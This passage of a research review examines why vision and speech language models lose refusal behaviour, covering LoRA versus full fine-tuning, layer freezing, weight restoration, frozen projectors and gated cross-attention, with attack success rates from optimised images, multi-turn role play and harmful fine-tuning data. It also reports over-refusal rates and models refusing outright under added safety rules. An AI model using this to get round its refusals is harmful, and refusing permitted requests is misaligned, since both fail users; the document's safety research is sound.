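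The choice of learning rate can affect how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on text classifiers trained to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 training runs per method. The first test was inconclusive. After the researchers selected better learning rates, LoRA reached 84.45% accuracy and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent. The new rates had raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.56.

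LoRA's accuracy in the first test also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.99 points. Recognising unsafe prompts is a different task from refusing them, so LLaVA's results may not vary by the same amount. Even so, a four-point difference between two individual models is weak evidence that one method is generally less safe than the other. The LLaVA comparison is better evidence against the original prediction, because LoRA trained far fewer parameters and showed no sign of protecting refusal.

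### Freezing some of the layers

Lee and colleagues tested whether the location of the changed weights matters. Their backbone, Llama 2 Chat 7B, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

Image training substantially changed the hidden states in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, and changed those in the deepest layers even more. The change in layers 6 to 14 appeared early in training.

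The larger change in hidden states in the deepest layers does not mean that the weights there changed more. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, so a difference that begins in layer 6 can grow as it passes through to layer 31. Comparing hidden states can therefore suggest where two models begin to diverge, but finding out which weights are responsible requires an intervention.

The researchers repeated the image training on the same data with different groups of layers frozen. In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused, and image accuracy is the average score on three image-understanding benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

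| Frozen layers | Number of layers | Text ASR | Multimodal ASR | Over-refusal | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 6 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 9 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 17 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 | 48.3 |

The number of changed weights did not determine how much refusal survived. Freezing layers 15 to 31, more than half of the layers, left the text ASR slightly higher than freezing nothing and lowered image accuracy by 16 points. Freezing layers 6 to 14, about half as many, lowered the text ASR by 17.3 points without reducing image accuracy.

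The baseline for this experiment is uncertain. Its text ASR (58.6%), multimodal ASR (97.3%) and over-refusal rate (25.1%) differ from those in the paper's main results (54.4%, 96.2% and 19.6%). All three baseline figures are within 0.2 points of those for the model that the researchers built from Vicuna (58.7%, 97.3% and 25.3%), so the row may contain the wrong model's safety scores.

With the main results as the baseline, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowers the text ASR by 13.1 points instead of 17.3, which is still a clear improvement. The increases from freezing the other groups are less certain, because they are about as large as the 4.2-point difference between the two baselines.

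Freezing the same layers while training the Vicuna-based model lowered its text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%, a smaller drop than in Llama 2.

Even in the better case, most of the safety loss remained. Llama 2 Chat had a text ASR of 10.4% before image training, so freezing layers 6 to 14 prevented about 30% to 36% of the increase, depending on the baseline. For Vicuna, which started at 11.6%, it prevented about 24%. Layers below the frozen ones can still change their input, and layers above can change how the model uses their output.

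*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found similar limits in text models. It froze the layers that its tests had linked to refusal, 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the rest on harmful requests and answers. Refusal still fell below its original level in all four models. When the training was milder, the freeze kept refusal near its original level in two models and preserved part of it in the other two. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in these milder tests preserved less refusal on average in all four models, so location mattered here too.

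### Restoring selected weights

A whole layer may be too coarse a unit to protect. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, chose individual columns of each weight matrix. Each column contains all the weights that multiply one component of the input.

The researchers started with a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B that they had already trained to refuse harmful requests about images. They then trained it with LoRA on six tasks in turn, including questions about driving scenes, image classification and reading text in photographs. The model's average attack success rate on three sets of harmful image requests rose from 2.86% to 42.56%. LoRA again failed to protect refusal, this time in a model that had learned refusal from images.

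Their method, Harmonious Parameter Adaptation, works after each round of training and combines the old weights with the new ones. It first gives every weight a safety score:

safety score = (old weight − new weight)² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

H is a matrix that the method computes from the model's activations on eight harmful requests, and j is the weight's column. A weight gets a high score if training changed it a lot and the model's responses to those requests are sensitive to it. The method computes a second score the same way from 128 examples of the new task, then averages both scores over each column.

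Next, it restores the old values of columns with high safety scores, giving priority to those that matter little for the new task. If a column matters for both safety and the new task, the method weighs one score against the other. It restores about 15% of the columns in the first layer, and this share falls steadily to 5% in the last. Finally, it removes the part of the remaining changes that points in the same direction as the old weights, to protect earlier tasks.

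This method brought the average ASR after all six tasks down to 4.75%, undoing about 95% of the increase. It also raised the average task score from 65.68 with ordinary training to 75.73, mainly because the model forgot less of the earlier tasks. The model still refused nearly as often as it had at the start, even though roughly nine tenths of the columns kept values from the new training.

Wang and colleagues also tested the layer-freezing method that Lee and colleagues used, but it did not help. The average ASR was 46.35%, compared with 42.56% for ordinary training. One possible reason is that this model had learned refusal from images, and refusal learned that way may depend on different weights from the refusal a backbone learns from text. The layers that matter for refusal in one model may therefore not be the right ones to protect in another.

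When the researchers tested the method's steps separately, restoring the columns with the highest safety scores alone lowered the ASR from 58.22% to 6.02%. This does not prove that the scores found the only weights that matter, because the main tests did not include restoring the same number of columns at random. That control would show how much of the recovery depends on choosing the right columns and how much comes from moving any tenth of the model back towards its earlier weights.

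The 58.22% in that test comes from a model trained on data to which the researchers had added 0.1% harmful examples. Without those examples, the ASR after ordinary LoRA training was 42.56%, almost 16 points lower. This makes it more plausible that a small number of harmful examples weakened the LoRA versions of LLaVA in the comparison by Zong and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used only LoRA, so their test doesn't show whether LoRA is more sensitive to such examples than full fine-tuning.

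Even so, harmless data had caused most of the damage before anyone added harmful examples.

### Does a lower rank help?

The number of trained weights sometimes matters. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, varied the LoRA rank while keeping the data, learning rate and number of training examples the same. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a multimodal model from Google, on photographs of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated subjects, with and without images, to see whether the harmful behaviour had spread.

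A language model scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (catastrophic). The researchers sampled three answers to every question and kept the worst score. With images, these scores averaged 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. Without images, they averaged 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128.

Lower ranks caused less damage here, as the simple prediction implies. But although rank 256 trains 32 times as many parameters as rank 8, its score with images was less than twice as high, and almost all of the increase had happened by rank 128. Even the smallest update substantially changed the model's answers about images.

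Raising the rank increased the number of trained weights, but it probably also made the total change to the weights larger. LoRA usually multiplies BA by a scaling factor, α/r, which developers can use to weaken each component as the rank rises. Gulati and Raval set α equal to r, so the factor was always 1, and at a higher rank more components could contribute at full strength.

The study also measures harmful answers to ordinary questions, not loss of refusal, whereas ASR counts how often a model goes along with harmful requests. Unlike ordinary image training data, the study's data deliberately taught harmful behaviour, and a higher rank gives the model more capacity to learn it. The results come from one fairly small model. The paper also gives exactly the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for rank 8 with entirely harmful data and for rank 128 with 10% harmful data, which needs checking.

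These results are consistent with the LLaVA comparison. When the method and harmful dataset are the same, a smaller update can do less damage. But LoRA is not necessarily safer than full fine-tuning, because the two methods can also differ in their learning rates and in how readily they learn from rare examples.

### Why protecting text refusal does little for images

Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped much less with image requests than with text. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the multimodal attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 91.5% for Llama 2 and from 97.3% to 93.7% for Vicuna, so both models still gave harmful answers to more than nine in ten requests.

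This is evidence against forgetting as the whole cause. The gap between text and multimodal ASR grew from 38.7 to 50.2 points when layers were frozen. If the only problem were a lost ability to refuse, a model that regained some of that ability on text should have regained a similar amount on images. The researchers suggest that the safety knowledge that survives from the backbone is mostly about text, so preserving it does little for harmful image requests. The text and image benchmarks contain different requests, which probably explains part of the gap, but there is no obvious reason for that part to grow when layers are frozen.

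The result does not show that unfamiliar inputs cause all of the remaining safety loss. Freezing layers 6 to 14 leaves 23 layers that can still change, and some of the damage in those layers may appear only when the model receives an image. Gulati and Raval found this kind of damage in a model trained with LoRA at rank 8, which behaved almost normally on text but much worse with images. The images cannot have been unfamiliar in the relevant sense, because the harmful training used images. LoRA had also changed the vision encoder, which text-only inputs do not use.

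Changed weights alone can also cause a large loss of safety on images. Wang and colleagues tested their model on the same image requests before and after the six tasks, so the rise in attack success rate from 2.86% to 42.56% must come from the weights. The rate rose most for harmless pictures with harmful instructions, from 0.18% to 76.88%, and went from 2.04% to 25.34% for harmful pictures.

A partly frozen backbone therefore cannot separate changed weights from unfamiliar inputs. That takes a backbone that is frozen completely.

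## Do models with an unchanged backbone still lose safety?

A multimodal model can lose safety even when its developers don't change any of the backbone's weights. In one comparison, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 26.1% of requests in plain text. MiniGPT-4, which joins a frozen Vicuna to a trained projector, gave harmful answers to between 48.0% and 59.5% of requests from the same benchmark when they came with images. It is uncertain whether both tests used the same version of Vicuna, but if they did, overwritten weights cannot explain the increase. Unfamiliar inputs may not explain all of it either, because a projector can also learn to produce outputs that make the backbone more likely to answer.

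### How BLIP-2 attaches images to a frozen model

In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an existing image encoder to an existing language model. They froze both to save computation and to keep them from forgetting what they had learned. They trained only a small network between the two, called the Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer), and a linear layer after it.

An image passes through the model in four steps:

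- The frozen image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, for example 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
- The Q-Former, which has 188 million parameters, starts from 32 learned queries. These are vectors that training adjusts like any other weights, and they are the same for every picture. Each query gathers information from the image features, and the result is 32 vectors of 768 numbers, about a tenth as much data as the encoder produced.
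- The linear layer converts these 32 vectors to the size of the language model's text vectors.
- The frozen language model receives the 32 vectors, followed by the text of the request, and writes an answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the Q-Former learns without the language model, by matching pictures to their captions and by generating captions itself. In the second, Li and colleagues attach the language model and train the Q-Former and linear layer to produce output that makes the language model generate the right caption. The error signal passes back through the language model, but its weights stay fixed.

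They later fine-tuned BLIP-2 for captioning and for answering questions about pictures. This time they also trained the image encoder but still kept the language model unchanged. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats BLIP-2 as a template for reusing language models this way.

### Why a frozen backbone cannot forget

Call the backbone's weights θ and the weights of the Q-Former and linear layer φ. Let E(x) be the text vectors for a request x, and P_φ(v) the vectors that the trained parts produce from a picture v. The probability of an answer y is then

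with a picture: p_θ(y | P_φ(v), E(x))

without a picture: p_θ(y | E(x))

Training changes only φ, which does not appear in the second line, so the model loses no safety on text-only inputs. Adding a picture leaves θ unchanged, so any increase in ASR must come from the added vectors P_φ(v), not from forgetting.

This argument assumes that nothing else about the test changes. Li and colleagues, for example, converted their frozen language models to lower numerical precision, although they found this did not hurt performance. The prompt format could matter more, because chat models learn to refuse requests in a particular conversation format, and a different one might weaken refusal even without an image. A fair test gives the backbone its text in the same format the multimodal model uses.

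### BLIP-2 probably had no refusal to lose

BLIP-2 itself is poor evidence about refusal because its backbones, from the OPT and FlanT5 language model families, were not safety-trained chat models. Li and colleagues describe OPT as "unsupervised-trained", meaning it had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions.

*OPT* (2022) reports safety tests of the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters. It performed about as well as an older dialogue model trained on Reddit, but worse on messages the test classed as unsafe. The paper concludes that anyone using OPT for dialogue should first fine-tune it on curated data to make it safer. This strongly suggests that OPT had no refusal training, though the paper does not say so explicitly. BLIP-2 used much smaller versions, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

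FlanT5 follows instructions, but it was trained mainly on language benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice or classification tasks. This training is unlikely to have taught it to refuse harmful requests.

If BLIP-2 answered a harmful request about a picture, its backbone would probably have answered the same request as text. Li and colleagues warn that BLIP-2 inherits its language model's risks, including offensive language and social bias. Testing whether a model loses its ability to refuse therefore requires the same design with a backbone that refuses harmful text requests.

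### InstructBLIP's results with images

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) built four models on the BLIP-2 design, two with FlanT5 and two with Vicuna. No BLIP-2 model with Vicuna existed, so they first repeated BLIP-2's training with Vicuna as the frozen backbone. They then trained all four models to follow instructions about images, using 13 public datasets. In this step they changed only the Q-Former and kept the image encoder and language model frozen.

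The Vicuna versions are the relevant ones, because Vicuna refuses most harmful requests. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna 7B version 1.5 answered only 3.28% of plain AdvBench requests. They tested both Vicuna versions, among ten vision-language models, on VLGuard, their own set of pictures and instructions. The test part has 558 harmless pictures, each with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and 442 harmful pictures, each with one instruction.

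The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The last column shows helpfulness, measured as the percentage of harmless requests for which GPT-4V, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to one GPT-4V had written.

| Model | Backbone | Harmless picture, harmful instruction | Harmful picture | Win rate on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | Vicuna 1.1 7B | 92.47 | 92.53 | 9.86 |
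| InstructBLIP 13B | Vicuna 1.1 13B | 96.42 | 98.64 | 10.57 |
| Otter | MPT 7B | 98.92 | 47.60 | 5.28 |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 68.46 | 74.43 | 19.51 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Llama 2 7B | 72.22 | 67.87 | 16.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87.46 | 72.62 | 18.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 1.5 13B | 80.65 | 55.88 | 21.54 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 88.17 | 87.33 | 12.21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen 7B | 87.99 | 42.44 | 13.19 |
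| InternLM-XComposer | InternLM 7B | 61.83 | 44.80 | 14.72 |

The InstructBLIP models, which have frozen backbones, had the highest average answer rates of the ten models across the two kinds of harmful request. They answered more often than LLaVA-1.5, whose developers trained the entire backbone. Freezing the backbone did not make InstructBLIP refuse often when it received images.

That does not yet show that images caused a loss of safety. Zong and colleagues did not test Vicuna 1.1 on text, so it is unknown how much safety, if any, the two InstructBLIP models lost on images. The text results for Vicuna 1.5 can't replace that test because they come from a different version and much blunter requests. VLGuard also includes many requests that a chat model might answer whether they came as text or images. Of the 442 harmful pictures, 91 fall under political content or professional advice, such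 as a picture of a home remedy for ringing ears with an instruction to follow it.

Giving the same requests to Vicuna would not be straightforward either. One harmful instruction asks for personal details about the people in the picture, which makes no sense without a picture. A researcher would have to replace a harmful picture with a written description, and the result would depend on how much the description revealed.

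The scoring may also make InstructBLIP look less safe than it is. Zong and colleagues scored replies mainly by checking for refusal phrases, so a one-word, irrelevant reply counts as an answer. Much of InstructBLIP's training data has short answers, although Dai and colleagues tried to keep the model from always being brief. Its low win rates on harmless requests suggest that many of its replies to them were not very useful, and the same is probably true of some of its replies to harmful requests.

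InstructBLIP may also have failed to recognize the harm. Dai and colleagues tested whether it could classify memes as hateful or not, using the Hateful Memes collection. The Vicuna versions scored 59.6 and 57.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, even though the prompt included the text of each meme. VLGuard takes 200 of its 1,000 test pictures from the same collection. A model that cannot tell that a meme is hateful is unlikely to refuse, even if its refusal training is intact.

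### MiniGPT-4 and its backbone on the same benchmark

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a proper comparison. It connected BLIP-2's frozen image encoder and Q-Former to a frozen Vicuna through a single linear layer, which was the only part trained. Training used about 5 million image-text pairs, followed by a short second stage on roughly 3,500 detailed descriptions.

The similarly named MiniGPT-v2 is not a frozen design, because its developers trained the backbone with LoRA.

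In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested MiniGPT-4 on HADES, a set of 750 harmful prompts with images. They used three kinds of image: pictures made and refined by an image generator to provoke harmful answers, pictures altered by an optimisation method for the same purpose, and ordinary pictures matching the prompts, found by web search. Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human feedback, labelled each answer as harmful or not.

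A second MiniGPT-4 was trained with a penalty on the distance between image vectors and text vectors. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Images | Vicuna 7B, text only | MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 26.1 | 48.0 | 37.2 |
| Optimised | 26.1 | 59.5 | 14.8 |
| From the web | 26.1 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Average | 26.1 | 54.4 | 30.1 |

If both columns involve the same frozen Vicuna, the safety loss with images is between 21.9 and 33.4 points, and none of it can come from forgetting. The web pictures matter most because they raised the rate by 29.6 points even though nobody had tuned them to break the model.

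However, the backbone may not have been the same. Zhu and colleagues used a Vicuna built on the original LLaMA. Yang and colleagues list Vicuna 1.5, a later release, as the backbone of their LLaVA models, and the text-only result may come from that version. If the older Vicuna was less safe on text, some of the 28.3-point average difference comes from the change of version.

We can also only infer that Vicuna stayed frozen in Yang and colleagues' tests. They trained MiniGPT-4 with its official code, which should train only the linear layer, but they describe fine-tuning in general as training all components together. Part of the official training data was also missing. The resulting model could not follow the instructions in two other safety benchmarks, so they reported only its HADES results.

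The two versions of MiniGPT-4 provide evidence that does not depend on the text-only score. Yang and colleagues trained the linear projector without the penalty in one version and with it in the other, and the average rate of harmful answers fell from 54.4% to 30.1% with the penalty. If Vicuna was frozen in both versions, the projector strongly affected how often the model gave harmful answers.

Much of that improvement came from the optimised images, where the rate fell by 44.7 points to well below Vicuna's rate on text. Making image vectors more like text should not by itself make a model safer than it is on text. One possible reason is that the images were tuned to the original projector and no longer worked on the new one. On the other two kinds of image, the penalty lowered the rate by 14.1 points on average, about half the amount by which MiniGPT-4's rate had exceeded the text-only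 rate.

Yang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA on these images, and it gave harmful answers 65.2% of the time on average. MiniGPT-4 was somewhat safer, as expected if changing the backbone adds to the problem. But the two models also differ in projectors and training data, and LLaVA was no worse than MiniGPT-4 on the optimised images.

### Comparing speech with its transcript

It is hard to write a text request equivalent to a picture, but a recording and its transcript can contain exactly the same words. In a speech model with a frozen backbone, such as Ultravox, the spoken and written requests go through the same backbone weights, so a researcher can compare how often the model refuses each.

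If the model refused harmful requests less often in speech than in text, that would be evidence against forgetting, but researchers would still need to check that it heard the requests correctly. A model that misses the one word that makes a request dangerous may respond as if the request were harmless. Asking it to transcribe each recording would catch many of these cases, and using the same synthetic voice throughout would remove differences in accent and tone.

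A spoken request can also convey anger, hesitation or urgency that a transcript lacks. Testing a model on the same words spoken in several ways would show how much of any difference in safety between speech and text comes from the way a person speaks.

### The projector as a learned prompt

If a language model loses safety while its weights are frozen, forgetting can't be the cause. The cause could be unfamiliar inputs, but it could also be how developers trained the projector, the network that produces the image vectors. They train it to make the language model produce particular kinds of output, and that training might itself result in vectors that make the model less likely to refuse.

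Developers can control a frozen language model with a soft prompt, a series of vectors that they tune until the model gives the output they want. A soft prompt works like a written instruction, except that its vectors need not correspond to words. Li and colleagues call BLIP-2's image vectors "soft visual prompts", and Zhu and colleagues also describe their projector's output as a soft prompt.

In caption training, the developer adjusts φ to minimise

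−log p_θ(caption | P_φ(v))

The training loss falls when the image vectors carry more information about the picture, but also when they make the model more inclined to start a fluent description, whatever the picture shows. A linear layer usually adds the same vector to every output, and that vector could act like an instruction to answer that accompanies every image.

This pressure might be especially strong with a chat model. Without an image, a natural reply to "Describe this image in detail" is that there is no image. Training the projector makes such replies less likely, and their wording resembles that of refusals of harmful requests. If both kinds of reply depend on some of the same directions in the hidden states, suppressing one could weaken the other. The studies of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 did not test this hypothesis.

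MiniGPT-4's training data fit the hypothesis. To make the second-stage data, Zhu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 pictures and ChatGPT correct the descriptions. They then filtered out common errors, including phrases that began "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". These were apologies for mistakes, not refusals, but removing them meant that the projector was trained on direct descriptions with fewer apologies.

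There is better evidence that a projector can change how a frozen model responds in general. After the first stage of training, MiniGPT-4 often repeated itself, broke off sentences or wrote irrelevant text. A second stage of only 400 steps, which took about seven minutes on one processor, made its answers much more natural. Since Vicuna was frozen throughout, the change must have come from the linear layer.

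Answer length is another example. Dai and colleagues asked several models who painted the Mona Lisa. InstructBLIP gave only the artist's name, while MiniGPT-4 wrote a paragraph about the painting. The researchers say InstructBLIP can adjust the length of its answers because of its varied training data and its design. This suggests that these trained parts can pass on a style of answering as well as the content of a picture. However, it is a single example, and the researchers do not say which version of InstructBLIP they used.

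InstructBLIP's Q-Former is even better able to do this, because it receives the text of the request along with the picture and can produce different image vectors for different questions about the same image. When Dai and colleagues withheld the request text from the Q-Former in the Vicuna 7B version, accuracy on one set of questions about videos fell from 52.2% to 36.8%. A Q-Former that adapts to the request could in principle learn to produce vectors that make the language model more likely to answer whatever the user asks.

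Training the connector between the image encoder and the language model can also make a frozen language model perform worse. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage of BLIP-2's training, the version with OPT became drastically worse at answering questions about images as the second stage went on. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT's weights did not change, so the decline came from the vectors it received.

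The results with the distance penalty do not show whether steering or unfamiliarity matters more for refusal. The penalty makes image vectors more like text, which should help refusal if unfamiliarity was the problem. It also limits the projector's ability to produce vectors that steer the model, though a vector close to text can still steer it, as an ordinary written instruction can.

Testing a frozen model throughout the projector's training could separate the two explanations. If the problem is unfamiliarity, refusal should improve as the image vectors become easier for the model to use. If the projector is learning to steer the model, refusal should get worse as the projector gets better at producing answers. Researchers would have to set aside incoherent replies from early in training, because some judges might count them as refusals and others as successful attacks.

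Another test would place the projector's average output before harmful text requests and, for comparison, do the same with random vectors of similar size. The average output contains little about any particular picture, and both it and the random vectors would be unfamiliar to the backbone. If the average output weakened refusal much more than the random vectors did, that would point to steering.

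A developer could also train the projector with a different target. For speech, the target could be the backbone's own answer to the written transcript, including its refusals. A spoken harmful request would then have a refusal as its target, so training would no longer push the projector to steer the model towards answering. If this also worked on harmful requests unlike any in the training data, the developer could restore refusal by retraining only the projector.

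## Does gated cross-attention preserve refusal?

Gated cross-attention can preserve a backbone's refusal of plain text exactly, as long as the model skips the added layers when there is no image. It doesn't guarantee this when there is an image. The most useful evidence comes from Meta's two Llama 3.2 Vision models. In one comparison, every model except the larger Llama gave safer answers when written descriptions replaced the images. However, Meta also gave both Llama models safety training, which could explain that exception even if freezing the backbone had no effect.

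### How Flamingo adds images

A projector places image vectors in the backbone's input, next to the text. Gated cross-attention instead adds image information to the hidden states of the text. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) used this design to connect images and videos to Chinchilla, a family of language models. It froze Chinchilla and the image encoder and trained only the parts between them.

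An image affects the text in five steps:

- As in BLIP-2, a trained network condenses the image encoder's features into a small set of vectors, in this case 64.
- A new block sits between two of the backbone's frozen blocks. There, the hidden state of each text token produces a query, and each image vector produces a key and a value.
- The block compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts.
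- The block multiplies this average by tanh(α) and adds the result to the token's hidden state. The gate α is a single number that training adjusts, and tanh converts it to a number between −1 and 1.
- A small feed-forward network with its own gate, β, adjusts the hidden state again before the next frozen block receives it.

If h is the token's hidden state and V the set of image vectors, the new block computes

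h′ = h + tanh(α) × CrossAttention(h, V)

h″ = h′ + tanh(β) × FeedForward(h′)

Both gates start at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new block adds nothing at first, and the model gives the same output as Chinchilla alone.

An invented example shows what the gate does. Suppose a hidden state has only two components, and the model refuses when the second is above 0.5. A harmful request produces the hidden state (2, 1), so the model refuses it. The user attaches an image, for which the cross-attention output is (3, −2). Leaving out the feed-forward step, the results are:

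- Closed gate, α = 0: (2, 1) + 0 × (3, −2) = (2, 1). The model still refuses.
- Partly open gate, α = 0.5: (2, 1) + 0.46 × (3, −2) = (3.38, 0.08). The model now answers.

The backbone has the same weights in both cases. A different image, or differently trained layers, could just as easily have moved the hidden state further into the refusing region.

Alayrac and colleagues tracked the gates in their smallest model and found that they opened quickly, moving away from zero in every layer. The gates were there to stabilise training. Removing them made training unstable and lowered the model's overall score on image and video tasks from 70.7 to 66.5. The gates keep the backbone's behaviour intact at the start of training, but once they have opened, an image can change it.

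### What happens when there is no image

In Flamingo, each text token can attend through cross-attention only to the last image before it. If there is no earlier image, the cross-attention step should add nothing.

That alone does not keep the backbone's behaviour the same, because the feed-forward network can work without an image. If cross-attention adds nothing, then h′ = h, but the block still computes

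h″ = h + tanh(β) × FeedForward(h)

Once training moves β away from zero, this differs from h. To preserve the backbone's behaviour on text, the model must therefore skip the whole new block when there is no image. If it does, the text-side loss is zero, as it is for a projector with a frozen backbone.

Alayrac and colleagues also trained their smallest model without freezing Chinchilla's weights, and the overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7. They call this catastrophic forgetting. Their result shows that a model with a frozen backbone need not be worse at image tasks, although Lee and colleagues say many early ones were.

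The scores cover only image and video tasks, so they don't measure refusal. Chinchilla was a pretrained language model without safety training, so, like BLIP-2's backbones, it probably rarely refused harmful requests even before vision was added.

### Which weights Meta froze in Llama 3.2 Vision

Llama 3.2 Vision, by contrast, has a safety-trained backbone. Meta built both the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions on the text-only Llama 3.1, according to the model card for *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*. Cross-attention layers feed features from an image encoder into the language model.

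The card does not list the weights that stayed frozen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives a recipe that closely matches the card's description. It follows Flamingo in adding cross-attention layers, with one after every fourth layer of the backbone. The main stages for images were:

| Stage | Backbone | Parts that Meta trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on about 6 billion image-text pairs | Llama 3 before instruction tuning, frozen | Image encoder and cross-attention layers |
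| Further training on about 500 million images, at higher resolution | The same, frozen | The same |
| Fine-tuning on conversations about images | Llama 3 after instruction tuning, frozen | The same |

Between the second and third stages, Meta replaced the backbone's weights with those of the instruction-tuned model. The new layers had therefore had most of their image training with a backbone that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Meta then kept the instruction-tuned weights frozen "to maintain text-only performance".

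The next stage was preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Meta fine-tuned the new parts in this stage too. The article concludes that Llama 3.2 responds to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does.

That is a deduction from the frozen weights, and it holds only if the backbone's weights are the same as those of the Llama 3.1 model in the comparison, the model skips the new layers when there is no image, and both models receive the same system prompt and conversation format. Since Meta has released the weights of both models, a researcher could check the first condition by comparing them, without testing any harmful requests.

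### What an image can change in a frozen backbone

The new layers are large. The cross-attention layers would add about 100 billion parameters to the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion. The 11- and 90-billion-parameter vision models presumably have backbones of 8 and 70 billion, so the image encoder and new layers add roughly a quarter to a third to their size. MiniGPT-4's training, by contrast, updated only one linear layer.

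Images can also affect the backbone at many depths. A backbone with 32 layers would have eight cross-attention layers, and each change to a hidden state feeds into every layer above it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training became numerically unstable after Meta added the image encoder, most likely because image information enters through all the cross-attention layers and small errors compound. Meta fixed this with more precise arithmetic, but differences between images can compound in the same way.

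Hidden states can therefore change even when the weights are frozen. A 2025 study of Llama 3.2 Vision reports that even a blank image brings the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests closer together. Other frozen models also mix image and text information. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that a vision adapter's output was nearly perpendicular to the text vectors at first but merged with them in later layers.

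Gated cross-attention makes inputs unfamiliar in a different way than a projector does. A projector gives the backbone vectors that may not match any word in its vocabulary. With cross-attention, the backbone's own layers process only text tokens, but the hidden states of those tokens now contain image or audio information that was absent during safety training. The refusal boundary can fail in either case.

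### How safe Llama 3.2 Vision is with images

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 multimodal models on harmful requests with images, first as single prompts and then as longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was safe, and it agreed with human labels 89% of the time on a sample of 150 answers from each model.

On single prompts, the 90B Llama model had the lowest ASR of the 17 models, at 10.68%. The 11B model ranked sixth at 15.88%, also behind GPT-4o (15.39%) and three InternVL models, including one with only 8 billion parameters (13.30%). The two LLaVA-NeXT models did worst, at 29.65% and 41.40%.

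In eight-turn conversations, the ASR rose to 42.23% for the 90B model and 49.60% for the 11B model. The images did not change as the conversations grew longer, so the increase comes from the added text, which included techniques such as role play.

These figures do not show how much safety the models lost to images, because there is no text-only result to compare them with. To measure that, Zhu and colleagues ran a separate test with MM-SafetyBench, an existing set of harmful requests with images. They had InternVL3-78B write a detailed description of each image, then gave the models the original question with the description in place of the image.

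The researchers found that every open model they tested, except the 90B Llama model, was safer with descriptions than with images. They conclude that the visual parts of these models may add risk.

The 11B model has the same design as the 90B model, and Meta reports the same safety measures for both, but the 11B model was safer with text than with images. If its backbone was frozen, as Meta's recipe indicates, overwritten weights cannot explain this difference, and gated cross-attention with a frozen backbone was not enough to make the model as safe with images as with text.

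Poor reading of the images probably does not explain why the two Llama models differed. Meta reports that the 11B model scored 88.4 and the 90B model 90.1 on questions about scanned documents. The gap is larger on college-level questions that require reasoning about images (50.7 and 60.3), so the smaller model might still miss a harmful meaning that depends on combining a picture with a question.

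The size of the exception is hard to judge because the results appear only in a plot, which also includes a different safety score for the SafeMT conversations. A written description can also leave out the dangerous detail or make explicit a danger that the picture only implied, and either would make a model look safer on text.

The judge also measured safety rather than refusal. Answers to legal, financial and health questions counted as safe only if they warned the user that they were not professional advice. Answers to political questions had to avoid taking sides. A model could therefore score differently on images and text because it omitted disclaimers more often with one than the other, even if it refused dangerous requests equally often with both.

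A low ASR might also come from refusing too much. SafeMT and MM-SafetyBench cannot detect this because they consist of harmful requests. When Zhu and colleagues added safety rules to the prompt, the two Llama models were especially prone to refusing outright instead of giving a safe answer, which suggests they refuse readily.

### Frozen weights or safety training?

The 90B model's result doesn't by itself show that gated cross-attention protects refusal, because Meta froze the backbone but also trained the model for safety. The model card describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for both helpfulness and safety. Meta also used the same safety measures as in Llama 3, included borderline and adversarial prompts in its safety data, and applied lessons from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

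Meta's *Responsible AI* page reports that every fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model went through image reasoning tests and extensive red-teaming with image inputs. If Meta used those findings in training, the model may have learned directly to refuse harmful requests that include images. The model card does not say how many safety examples contained images, and the only image-specific risk it mentions mitigating is identifying people in pictures.
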